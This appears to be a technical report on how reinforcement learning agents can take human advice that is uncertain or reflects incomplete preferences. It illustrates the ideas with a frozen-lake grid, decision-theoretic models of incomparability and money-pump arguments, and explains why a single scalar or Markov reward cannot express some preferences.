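# Representing uncertain human advice for reinforcement learning agents

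## Reinforcement learning and the ways human advice enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that bring larger totals. Engineers use the method when they can score an outcome but cannot write down the steps that lead to it. They have used it to tune running manufacturing processes and to repair faulty software models.

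Trial and error is slow, and people often know something about a task before the agent has learned anything. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn from what people told it. The first working system of this kind, from around 1981, played cards and took its rules and hints as expressions in the programming language LISP. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) surveys later work and defines advice as any teaching signal that a person can give without performing the task. This definition excludes demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task.

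Much of this work assumes that the advisor knows the right answer and can state it, but this report is about advisors who do not know the answer or cannot state it.

### States, actions, rewards and values

A *state* is the situation in which the agent finds itself, and an *action* is something it can do there. The agent's *policy* is its rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each available action, written π(a | s). After every action the environment moves to a new state and yields a *reward*, a single real number. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an *episode*. The *return* G is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment,

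G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return.

A *value function* gives that expectation. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a in s and then follows its policy. Some learning algorithms estimate Q and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, without a value function. The central proposal on this subject uses one of these, a policy-gradient method.

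A policy-gradient learner of the simplest kind keeps a numerical preference w(s, a) for every action in every state and converts the preferences into probabilities, the higher preference getting the higher probability. After an episode it goes back over the actions it took and shifts the preferences in proportion to the return that followed each one, so that an action followed by a large return becomes more probable. In symbols, with γ = 1,

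π(a | s) = exp w(s, a) / Σ_b exp w(s, b)

w ← w + α G ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which the preferences must move to make action a more likely in state s. The return multiplies the whole step, so a return of zero leaves the preferences unchanged.

### The frozen lake

Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explain their method on a small grid world, a vehicle crossing a frozen lake. They took it from a standard collection of practice problems, and the documentation page for Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* gives the usual 4×4 map:

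| | column 0 | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **row 0** | Start | ice | ice | ice |
| **row 1** | ice | hole | ice | hole |
| **row 2** | ice | ice | ice | hole |
| **row 3** | hole | ice | ice | Goal |

Tile [1, 2] is in row 1, column 2. Each tile is a state, and the four actions are left, down, right and up. A move off the edge leaves the vehicle in place. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, while falling into a hole or moving onto ice earns 0. The episode ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, falls into a hole or has made 100 moves. In Farama's default version, the ice is slippery and the vehicle often slides sideways, but Dagenais and David let every move succeed.

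With these rewards and γ = 1, the value of a tile is the probability of reaching the goal from it. An untrained agent picks each direction with probability 0.25, and the values for that policy can be calculated exactly. The value is about 0.44 on [3, 2], right beside the goal, and about 0.014 at the start, so the agent reaches the goal in roughly one episode out of seventy.

All the other episodes, including those that end in a fall, have a return of zero, so under the update rule above they change nothing. The plain policy-gradient learner gets the same 0 for driving into the hole at [1, 1] as for wandering harmlessly, and it is just as likely to drive into the hole next time. The agent's difficulty is reaching its first success, and there is about one chance in four that its first hundred episodes contain none. When it does succeed, the change is large. With the learning rate of 0.9 that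 Dagenais and David use, a single update with a return of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action from 0.25 to 0.45 and lowers each of the other three to 0.18.

The task quickly gets harder as the lake grows. In *Foundations for Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, David and Dagenais tested agents on a 12×12 map in which a fifth of the tiles are holes, and averaged the results over 30 runs of 10,000 episodes each. An agent that moved at random collected an average reward of 0.033 per run, or one success in 300,000 episodes. The unadvised learner averaged 698 out of a possible 10,000, even though David and Dagenais had tuned the settings in its favour. Their 2024 preprint reported that the unadvised agent behaves acceptably on this map after 5,000 episodes. An agent that reliably reached the goal from then on would collect about 5,000,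 so the average of 698 suggests that in most runs the agent found a route much later or never found one.

A person who can see the map could shorten this process with brief advice. The vehicle should avoid [1, 1] and head for [1, 2] or [2, 1], since every route to the goal passes through one of those two tiles.

### Four places where advice can enter

Najar and Chetouani sort the methods by where in the learning process the advice takes effect. Rewards feed a value function (if the agent has one), the value function or the rewards shape the policy, and the policy produces a decision. Advice can enter at the rewards, the value function, the policy or the decision.

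**Reward shaping** adds the advisor's number, Rʰ, to the environment's reward, R, so the agent learns from R′ = R + Rʰ. On the lake, the advisor might grant 0.1 each time the vehicle enters [2, 1]. The agent then receives its first reward after three moves instead of six, and because the return sums all later rewards, the bonus also strengthens the moves that led to that tile. But the agent can learn to stay near the tile when the advisor meant it to continue to the goal. A vehicle that shuttles between [2, 0] and [2, 1] until the hundred moves run out enters the bonus tile 49 times and earns 4.9, while one that drives straight to the goal through [2, 1] earns 1.1.

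**Value shaping** treats the advice as information about how good an action is, and adds it to the value function: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a), where Ĥ is a model of the advisor's feedback and β is a weight that shrinks over time. Suppose the advisor objects to moving down from [0, 1] into the hole. The estimate for that one action falls, and an agent that picks the highest estimate avoids it immediately. If the objection were given as a negative reward instead, it would also count against the earlier move from the start to [0, 1], which was sound. Human feedback usually concerns the action just taken. Najar and Chetouani report that Knox and Stone compared several discount factors for human feedback and got the best results with zero, which amounts to treating the feedback as a value rather than a reward.

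**Policy shaping** changes the action probabilities directly. In a version from Griffith and colleagues in 2013, the program infers from the feedback what policy the advisor has in mind and multiplies it by the agent's own. Suppose the agent on [0, 1] has come to favour moving down, into the hole. It gives left, down, right and up the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, while the advisor's inferred probabilities are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Multiplying each pair and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives about 0.27, 0.18, 0.27 and 0.27, so moving down goes from the most likely action to the least likely. According to Najar and Chetouani, this method did better than reward shaping and two other ways of combining feedback with learning.

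**Decision biasing** changes only the agent's immediate choice of action, not its rewards, values or policy. Suppose the vehicle is on [0, 1] and the advisor rules out "down". The agent picks among the other three actions, but its stored probability for "down" is still 0.25. If the advisor is away the next time the vehicle reaches that tile, the warning has no effect. The agent can still learn from such advice, but only through what happens afterwards, for instance if the restriction steers it to the goal and it receives a reward of 1.

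The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. One method adds Ĥ to the Q-values only when the agent chooses an action and leaves Q itself unchanged. Najar and Chetouani classify it as policy shaping because it builds a lasting model of the advisor, but it could equally count as decision biasing because of its effect on the agent.

Dagenais and David chose policy shaping. A policy-gradient learner has no value function to adjust, and theirs stores its policy as a table with one row per tile, so a programmer can find and change the exact entries that a piece of advice concerns. Because a policy consists of probabilities, any advice must eventually be converted into changes in those probabilities.

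### Two advisors with a problem

All four routes begin with advice in a form the program can use. Najar and Chetouani list these forms of feedback on the agent's actions: a number between −1 and 1, a choice of −1 or 1, a word of praise, and a label of "correct" or "wrong". Some advisors have a state of mind that does not fit any of these.

The first advisor has to judge between a fast route and a safe one. This choice hardly arises on the small lake, where the shortest crossings all take six moves, but it does on a larger lake with slippery ice. One route there takes 22 moves and runs along the edges of several holes, while another takes 34 moves over open ice. The advisor has studied both routes and knows how often a vehicle slips. She cares about both time and the vehicle, and she prefers neither route, yet she does not think they are equally good. Her preferences are therefore incomplete.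 If she gives one route a higher number, she reports a preference she does not have, but if she gives both the same number, she reports that they are equally good, which she denies.

In an example from Dagenais and David, the second advisor stands in the bottom-left corner of the 4×4 lake and has never seen the top-right corner. They treat her as fully certain about her own tile, [3, 0], and fully uncertain about [0, 3], six moves away, with the uncertainty growing by a sixth with each move. Advisors rate tiles from −2 to 2. For [0, 3], a rating of −2 or 2 would be a guess. She has no grounds for a rating of 0 either, because it would mean that the tile is neither good nor bad. A probability of one half that the tile is safe would also misrepresent her ignorance, because it means that safe and unsafe are equally likely.

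She could say nothing about that tile, which may be right when she knows nothing about it. But silence does not help with tiles she knows only partly. She has some idea of [1, 2] from a distance, and if she says nothing about it, the agent loses a hint that is probably worth having. She needs a way to give the hint and indicate how little she knows.

Both advisors hesitate to give the program a number, but for different reasons. The first has already looked and still hesitates, while the second could settle her question by driving to the far corner and looking.

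### Where the proposal came from

Dagenais and David, who work on software engineering at McMaster University in Canada, describe their method in full in the 2024 preprint. They write each piece of advice as an opinion in subjective logic, an extension of probabilistic logic in which a statement carries separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and then merge the opinion into the agent's policy. They justify this largely by timing, arguing that people form opinions well before they have hard evidence, and that an uncertain hint at the start of learning may be more useful than a firm one that arrives late. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), a conference paper, applies the method to a software engineering problem, finding long sequences of the rules by which engineers rewrite models of software and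 machines. The test case is still the frozen lake, with each move of the vehicle expressed as such a rule. In an extended manuscript from 2026, David and Dagenais compare subjective logic with other ways of representing uncertainty, using requirements taken from a 2024 critique of preference models by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues.

That last step links the two advisors' problems. One complaint in the critique is that a single reward number cannot represent incomplete preferences, which is the first advisor's problem. David and Dagenais cite it as a reason to record the advisor's uncertainty separately from her belief, which remedies the second advisor's problem.

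## Incomplete preferences

Economists have a precise description for the advisor who cannot rank the 22-move route against the 34-move route, although most of their theory assumes that she does not exist. They start from a single relation, *weak preference*, written x ≽ y, which holds when a person finds x at least as good as y. Asking about it in both directions gives four cases:

| Is x ≽ y? | Is y ≽ x? | Relation | Symbol |
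|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x | x ≻ y |
| no | yes | strict preference for y | y ≻ x |
| yes | yes | indifference | x ~ y |
| no | no | incomparability | x ∥ y |

The *completeness* axiom rules out the last row by requiring that, for any two options, x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory combines completeness with transitivity (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z) and two conditions on lotteries, called independence and continuity. A person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks options as if by the expected value of a single number.

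The founders of the theory were not sure about completeness. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) quotes their remark that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither rank two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. In 1962, Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without the completeness axiom and asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

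### The small-improvement test

An observer cannot distinguish indifference from incomparability just by watching what someone chooses. An advisor who recommends the short route on Monday and the long one on Tuesday may find them equally good, or she may be unable to rank them and have picked arbitrarily. The usual test is to make one option slightly better and ask again.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives examples of indifference and incomplete preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer the first if a dollar is added to it. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and the return of a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

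Suppose a person prefers neither A nor B, and let A+ be a slightly improved version of A, so that A+ ≻ A. If she were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity she would prefer A+ to B. If she does not, she is not indifferent between A and B, so they are incomparable. On the lake, suppose a shortcut reduces the fast route from 22 moves to 21 at the same risk. The advisor prefers the new version to the old one, but if she still cannot rank it against the safe route, she did not consider the two original routes equally good.

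The test assumes that preferences are transitive, and can wrongly indicate incompleteness when they are not. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If one lump is A, three lumps are A+ and two are B, he prefers A+ to A, does not prefer A+ to B, and is indifferent between A and B. His preferences are complete but not transitive. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) and much other work on the subject start from cases like the egg and the album, and van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the exact rationality conditions under which such cases reveal incompleteness. In practice, an improvement should be small but large enough for the person to notice.

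### A set of utilities instead of one

Aumann's approach was to keep the other axioms and replace the single utility function with a set of them, 𝒰. One option is weakly preferred to another exactly when every function in the set agrees:

x ≽ y if and only if E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in 𝒰

If all the functions give the two options the same expected value, the person is indifferent. If some put x higher and others put y higher, the options are incomparable. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that a set of utility functions like this can represent preferences over lotteries if the preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness and the set of prizes is a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes meets the condition on prizes. The preferences also determine the set of utilities uniquely, in a well-defined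 sense.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose an option has a score on each of two values, say speed and safety, and take

A = (10, 0), A+ = (11, 0), B = (0, 10).

The person's utility is a weighted sum, u(x) = w x₁ + (1 − w) x₂, where w is the weight on the first value. She is not willing to choose a single weight, but she accepts any from 0.3 to 0.7.

| | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
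| **A** | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| **A+** | 3.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| **B** | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

A+ beats A at every weight, so she prefers it. B beats both at 0.3 and loses to both at 0.7, so she does not rank B against either. The small-improvement test is designed to detect this pattern. A person with the single weight 0.5 would be indifferent between A and B and would prefer A+ to B.

She can still rank many options against B. An option (x, 0) is better than B at every weight if x is above about 23.3, and worse at every weight if x is below about 4.3. If she narrows her weights to the range from 0.45 to 0.55, those limits become about 12.2 and 8.2. The example also shows that incomparability is not transitive, unlike indifference under the standard axioms. She can't rank A against B or B against A+, but she can easily rank A against A+.

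Truman Bewley's version uses one utility function and a set of probability distributions, Π. As Nielsen and Rigotti describe it, x ≽ y exactly when x has at least as high an expected utility as y under every distribution in Π. The numbers above also fit this version if A pays 10 when the ice on a certain tile is sound and nothing otherwise, B pays 10 when it is unsound and nothing otherwise, and the person is prepared to accept any probability of sound ice from 0.3 to 0.7. Every figure in the table stays the same, and the same pairs remain unranked.

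However, the two advisors need different things to restore the ranking. Testing the ice would replace one advisor's range of probabilities with a 0 or a 1, but inspecting the lake would not tell the other how much safety to give up for speed. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) calls the two conditions indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. A person can have both, and a model by Galaabaatar and Karni covers that case by requiring agreement across every combination of a utility and a probability distribution.

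### Why a ranking is missing

A range of weights describes the advisor's hesitation without explaining it. One explanation is that speed and safety are *incommensurable* values, which have no common measure. Joseph Raz holds that sometimes neither of two options is better and they are not equal either, and that this is a fact about the options, not a gap in anyone's knowledge. Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different goods in different ways, a friend with love and a tool for its use, so comparing their overall worth often has no point. Ruth Chang agrees that two options can be unequal without either being better, but denies that they must then be incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Such options would still fall in the last row of the table at the start of this section, because the table uses only weak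 preference in each direction and so has no separate row for them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) bring this debate into machine learning, objecting that utility and reward functions neglect incommensurable values.

The advisor may instead not have finished thinking. If she received the two maps a minute ago, she has no ranking yet but may have one later. Gustafsson does not count this as incompleteness. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options on comparing them, and likens it to a calculator, which stores no list of sums but can work out any sum on request. On this account, her preferences are incomplete only if she would still have no ranking after comparing the two routes, whether or not she ever compares them.

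She may also have a complete ranking and not know what it is. Perhaps her true weight is 0.45, and she could discover it by watching her own choices for a month. She could then treat the weight as an unknown quantity and average over its possible values. If she thought all weights from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, the average would be 0.5, and A+ would have an expected score of 5.5 against 5 for B, which would give her a reason to choose A+. If the values are incommensurable, there is no true weight for her to be uncertain about, so she has no such justification for averaging.

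Some philosophers think that all apparent incomparability is ignorance of this sort. Others, notably John Broome, think that it is vagueness, and that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* considers a choice between a career as a clarinettist and one in law, where it seems reasonable to refuse to judge either at least as preferred as the other. Such preferences are either incomplete or indeterminate. On the indeterminacy reading, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example with A and B is one acceptable way of making "better" precise. The statement that A+ is better than B is true at some of these weights and false at others, so overall it is neither true nor false. On the incompleteness reading it is false, as the small-improvement test requires. On one common treatment of vagueness, indeterminate preferences are still complete,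 because at every weight one option is better or the two are equal.

Broome's argument concerns the edges of the zone in which neither option seems better, as A improves in tiny steps from clearly worse than B to clearly better. Nobody believes that the zone begins or ends at an exact step, and the limits of 4.3 and 23.3 above are exact only because the example assumed exact limits on the weights. So there should be steps near the upper edge where B is definitely not better than A, but it is unclear whether A is better than B. Broome's principle is that A is better in all such cases. That would leave no blurred edge, so he concludes that the zone consists of vagueness throughout and contains no true incomparability. The principle is the weak point of the argument. A case still looks borderline when only one answer has been excluded, and it seems too quick to conclude that A is definitely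 better.

If an advisor can enter only a single weight, it will misrepresent her preferences whether her values are incommensurable or her standard of "better" is vague, so it makes little difference here which view is right. Different treatment is needed if she has a definite weight and could find it with more time or better questions.

### The money-pump argument

Gustafsson argues that rational preferences have to be complete, because a person with incomplete ones can end up paying for something she could have kept for nothing. This kind of argument is called a *money pump*, and Thornley credits the simplest one for incomplete preferences to Chang. A person who holds A+ may swap it for B, since she does not prefer A+ to B, and may then swap B for A, since she does not prefer B to A. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers to A.

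But nothing forced her to make either swap. She could have stopped at B, and whoever was trying to exploit her would then have gained nothing but an exchange of goods. Gustafsson therefore constructs a series of offers in which she is rationally required to lose. His premises, in plain words, are these:

1. Incomparability survives small losses on both sides. If A and B are incomparable, so are some slightly worse A and B, and A and some slightly worse B.
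2. It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
3. Only the options that are still open bear on what it is rational to choose now.
4. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person later happens to do.
6. A rational person predicts her later choices and takes them into account.
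7. The series of offers is possible, and preferences that force irrational conduct in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Premises 2 to 5 imply a rule of precaution. Swapping A+ for B and then B for A is irrational by premise 2, so by premise 4 one of the swaps is a mistake. The mistake must be giving up A+, because when she swaps B for A, A+ is already gone and she prefers neither remaining option to the other. By premise 5, giving up A+ is a mistake even if she then keeps B. So a rational person does not give up an option when her later choice could leave her with a worse version of it and could not get her anything she prefers to it.

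Now let her hold (10, 0), with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 as before, and tell her in advance that she will get up to four offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | ends with (9, 0) | goes on to offer 2 |
| **2** | ends with (8, 0) | goes on to offer 3 |
| **3** | ends with (0, 10) | goes on to offer 4 |
| **4** | ends with (0, 9) | keeps (10, 0) |

She reasons backwards. At offer 4 she may accept or refuse, since (0, 9) and (10, 0) are incomparable. At offer 3, accepting gives her (0, 10), while refusing might lead to (0, 9), which is worse, and cannot lead to anything she prefers, so she accepts by the rule of precaution. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between (8, 0) and (0, 10), which are also incomparable, so she might take either. At offer 1, accepting gives her (9, 0), while refusing might lead to (8, 0) and cannot lead to anything she prefers, so she accepts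 by the same rule. She therefore loses one unit of the first value, although she could have kept (10, 0) by refusing every offer.

Thornley replies that she can avoid all this by remembering what she has turned down and never choosing an option that she strictly disprefers to one she has already refused. If she has refused (9, 0), she will not take (8, 0), and if she has refused (0, 10), she will not take (0, 9). She ends up with (0, 10) or (10, 0), and neither is a worse version of anything she could have had.

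The policy also never makes her act against a preference, provided that she knows the offers in advance, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. To do so, it would have to forbid some option X, because she once refused a better option Z, and leave her with an option Y that she likes less than X. Both X and Y would then be worse than Z, so she would have foreseen that choice and not refused Z.

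Gustafsson had considered a policy of this type, under which a person sticks to a plan as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. He concedes that the policy does not require her to choose against her preferences, but he objects that it gives her no reason to stick to the plan. Her only reason for avoiding (0, 9) was that (0, 10) was available, and at offer 4 it no longer is. Taking (0, 9) makes her refusal of offer 3 look foolish, but that refusal is in the past. This objection restates premise 3, and the dispute depends on whether that premise is true.

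The premise is plausible as a warning against letting sunk costs affect decisions, but here it implies that a rational person must pay to avoid a mistake she is certain not to make. Suppose she knows that she will follow Thornley's policy. Refusing offer 1 is then safe, yet Gustafsson's rule still requires her to pay, because his argument for it does not depend on what she believes about her later choices. It seems more reasonable to give up the premise when remembering the past has no drawback, and without it the argument does not show that incomplete preferences are irrational.

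Another objection to Thornley is that a person who follows the policy acts as if her preferences were complete, so their incompleteness makes no practical difference. This is true of a single series of trades but not of her conduct as a whole. On one occasion she might swap A for B and then decline to swap B for A+. On another she might start with B and swap it for A. If her preferences were fixed, complete and transitive, the first occasion would mean that she prefers B to A and the second that she does not.

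Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence all assume completeness, so much of the rest of expected utility theory depends on whether completeness can be defended. The question matters less for advice to a learning agent, because even a sound money-pump argument would show only that the advisor ought to have a ranking, and she might still lack one when she gives advice.

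### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Incompleteness is hard to detect in experiments because they usually make people choose. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, worked around this with two urns. One held 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. The other held 100 balls in a known proportion, which changed by five balls per row over 21 rows, from all red to all black. Participants picked a colour that would win them €15 if drawn. In each row, they then chose an urn to draw from or ticked "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

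A person who settles on one probability for the unknown urn should tick that box at most once. If she thinks her colour has an even chance, only the row with 50 winning balls is a tie. But if she accepts every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, she cannot rank the urns in the rows with 45, 50 and 55 winning balls, and she may tick the box in all three. About half the participants ticked it more than once. Carelessness does not explain this well, because hardly anyone did so when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn. The same pattern appeared in another experiment with a higher prize on the unknown urn.

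The box had a drawback because it triggered a random draw as well as recording hesitation. A participant with complete preferences might like the draw for its own sake, because it spreads her risk between a known urn and an unknown one. When Cettolin and Riedl (2019) published the work in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, they made the more limited claim that about half the participants behaved inconsistently with models that assume both completeness and "certainty independence", roughly the condition that mixing two options with the same sure outcome leaves their ranking unchanged. They also added a second experiment to distinguish models that drop completeness from models that drop certainty independence.

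Nielsen and Rigotti removed the random draw. They asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was, while another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. For someone who cares only about the average payment, these gambles are equal when the probability of a verb is 5/14, or about 0.36, and many participants put it near one third. Participants could prefer either gamble, report an exact tie, or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". The answers trained a program that later chose between two new gambles on the participant's behalf. The program ignored every "don't know", so participants had a reason to answer honestly instead of guessing.

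In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but the answer was given in only 2% to 3% of all comparisons. Those who used it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and at most 17 times. Participants distinguished it from a tie. When offered two identical gambles, 93% called them equal and fewer than 1% said they did not know. Participants also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payments and "don't know" between gambles that were further apart, which fits the idea that large trade-offs are harder to judge.

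The same experiment helps distinguish Aumann's model from Bewley's. Among people who were sure of the probability of a verb, 36% answered "don't know" at least once, compared with 43% of those who were unsure, a difference of borderline statistical significance. People who were sure should rarely have given that answer if uncertain probabilities were the main cause. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact probability, 37% still answered "don't know" at least once. They conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from unsettled tastes, in this case attitudes to risk, and that more information would do little to remove it. In a separate test they withheld some payments and wrote others as needlessly complicated sums, and the share rose to 76%, so missing information can evidently cause the same answer when enough is missing.

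Each participant also faced the same 50 comparisons without the options of a tie or "don't know". They contradicted 14% of the strict preferences they had stated, and 95% of participants did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as a sign that people have incomplete preferences without realizing it. The 95% is weaker evidence than it looks, because random slips at a rate of 14% would produce at least one reversal in nearly everyone over that many comparisons. Their interpretation is better supported by the fact that reversals were most common on the questions where other participants most often answered "don't know". But people also make more slips on difficult questions, even when they do have a ranking.

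"I don't know how I rank" is also a broad answer. People can give it because their values are incommensurable, because they have not finished thinking, or because they have a ranking they cannot identify. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked those who had used it for their reasons, 75% answered that they were unsure which option they liked better, and 17% could not work out how to weigh one against the other. Gambles for small sums of money involve only one kind of good, so they are unlikely to reveal incommensurable values. The advisor on the lake has to weigh time against damage to a vehicle, so the 2% to 3% is probably too low for her.

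## What a single reward number can and cannot express

When an advisor cannot rank a fast route against a safe one, any pair of rewards she enters will misstate her view. A scalar reward gives every route a return, which is a real number. Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so an agent that maximises return must treat one route as better or both as equally good.

Equal returns do not solve the problem. Call the fast route F and the safe route S, and suppose that she sets G(F) = G(S). Let F+ be the fast route with the shortcut that saves one move. She prefers F+ to F, and if the returns respect that preference, then

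G(F+) > G(F) = G(S).

The agent now ranks F+ above S, but she does not. A tie in return therefore represents indifference, which fails the small-improvement test. She could raise S's return slightly above that of F+, but then the agent would prefer S to both versions of the fast route, even though she doesn't prefer it to either.

The proof does not depend on where the numbers come from. A person may enter them, or a formula may compute them from the whole episode. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares expected returns, which are also real numbers.

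### What the number keeps

A scalar can still respect every strict preference the advisor has. In the earlier example, A = (10, 0), A+ = (11, 0), B = (0, 10), and she accepts any weight from 0.3 to 0.7 on the first value. If she prefers one option to another, it scores at least as high at every weight in that range and higher at some. The difference between two scores is linear in the weight, so the preferred option also scores higher at 0.5, and an engineer who fixes the weight there will never contradict her preferences.

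The same is true of the weights 0.4 and 0.6, but B beats A by 6 to 4 at 0.4 and loses by the same score at 0.6. Her preferences give the engineer no reason to choose one of these weights over another, even though the agent's behavior depends on the choice.

We also cannot tell afterwards which rankings were hers. At a weight of 0.5, A+ scores higher than A and B by the same margin. She preferred A+ to A, but A+ scores higher than B only because of the arithmetic.

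Value functions have the same limit, because V(s) and Q(s, a) are averages of returns. They also don't show how much evidence supports each value. A value of 0.5 on the lake may come from a thousand test crossings, half of which succeeded, or from a guess about a tile nobody has visited. An agent that receives only the value treats the two alike.

### Rewards that depend only on the current step

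Much of the research on the limits of reward concerns a narrower problem. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step: the state, the action and perhaps the state that follows. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks they can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through rewards. The task can take three forms:

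- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher expected return from the start than every policy outside the set;
- an ordering of policies, in which Alice may call some great, some good and some bad;
- an ordering of trajectories, where a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

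Both orderings may be partial. The reward must reproduce the comparisons Alice states but may rank the pairs she leaves out in any way, so by this standard it can express a partial ordering while adding rankings she does not hold. Incomparable options are therefore not the cause of the impossibility results that Abel and colleagues prove.

They prove that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example can be adapted to a survey vehicle on a lake, which passes two islands in turn and can go left or right of each. Alice wants it to pass them on different sides so that it photographs both shores, but she does not care which side comes first. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for passing the first island on the left and on the right, and l₂ and r₂ the rewards at the second.

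| Course | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| **left, right** | l₁ + r₂ | yes |
| **right, left** | r₁ + l₂ | yes |
| **left, left** | l₁ + l₂ | no |
| **right, right** | r₁ + r₂ | no |

The two acceptable returns add up to l₁ + r₁ + l₂ + r₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable returns were larger than both unacceptable ones, their sum would be larger too, so no choice of the four rewards works. Discounting the second step by γ does not help, because γ multiplies l₂ and r₂ in both sums. Abel and colleagues mention a similar task on a grid, "always move in the same direction", where the correct move on one tile again depends on the moves made on others.

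A reward that depends on the vehicle's history solves the island problem. It is 1 at the second island if the vehicle has changed sides and 0 otherwise, which is still a single number per step. Alternatively, the programmer can add the first turn to the state, which makes the same reward Markov. Neither change helps the advisor with two routes, because a reward that depends on the whole history still gives each route a number.

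A reward can impose a ranking on options that the designer finds equally acceptable. Suppose, in a variant of the task, that Alice accepts every course except passing both islands on the right. If the three acceptable courses must have the same return, then l₁ = r₁ and l₂ = r₂, and the unacceptable course gets that return as well. She can separate it from the others by giving a reward of 1 for every pass on the left. The returns are then 2 for left-left, 1 for each mixed course and 0 for right-right. A learner will avoid right-right, but it will also settle on left-left, even though Alice finds the mixed courses just as acceptable.

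Inexpressible tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. For each set, they ran an algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

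### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed more broadly that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They acknowledged that an agent may have several objectives, but wrote that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives".

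Vamplew, Smith and colleagues argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that weighted sums can miss good compromises. For example, three options might score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight selects the compromise, although a person who wants a tolerable score on both would choose it. This is a sound objection to weighted sums, but it does not rule out scalar reward. The smaller of the two scores is also a single number, and an agent that receives it as its reward at the end of the episode will choose (4, 4).

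Their objection from lexicographic preferences is harder to answer. Such preferences put one value strictly first and use the next only to break ties. Suppose an advisor wants no extra risk of a fall, however much time it would save. An engineer sets a penalty of 1 per move and 1,000 for a fall. On a lake where no crossing takes more than 100 moves, these penalties rank every safe crossing above every fall. But an extra 1 in 2,000 risk of a fall adds only 0.5 to the expected penalty, so the agent will accept it to save a single move. Raising the penalty for a fall to 10,000 moves the problem to risks below 1 in 10,000, and no finite penalty removes it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses both this problem and incompleteness. "Non-Archimedean" utilities allow one value to outweigh any amount of another.

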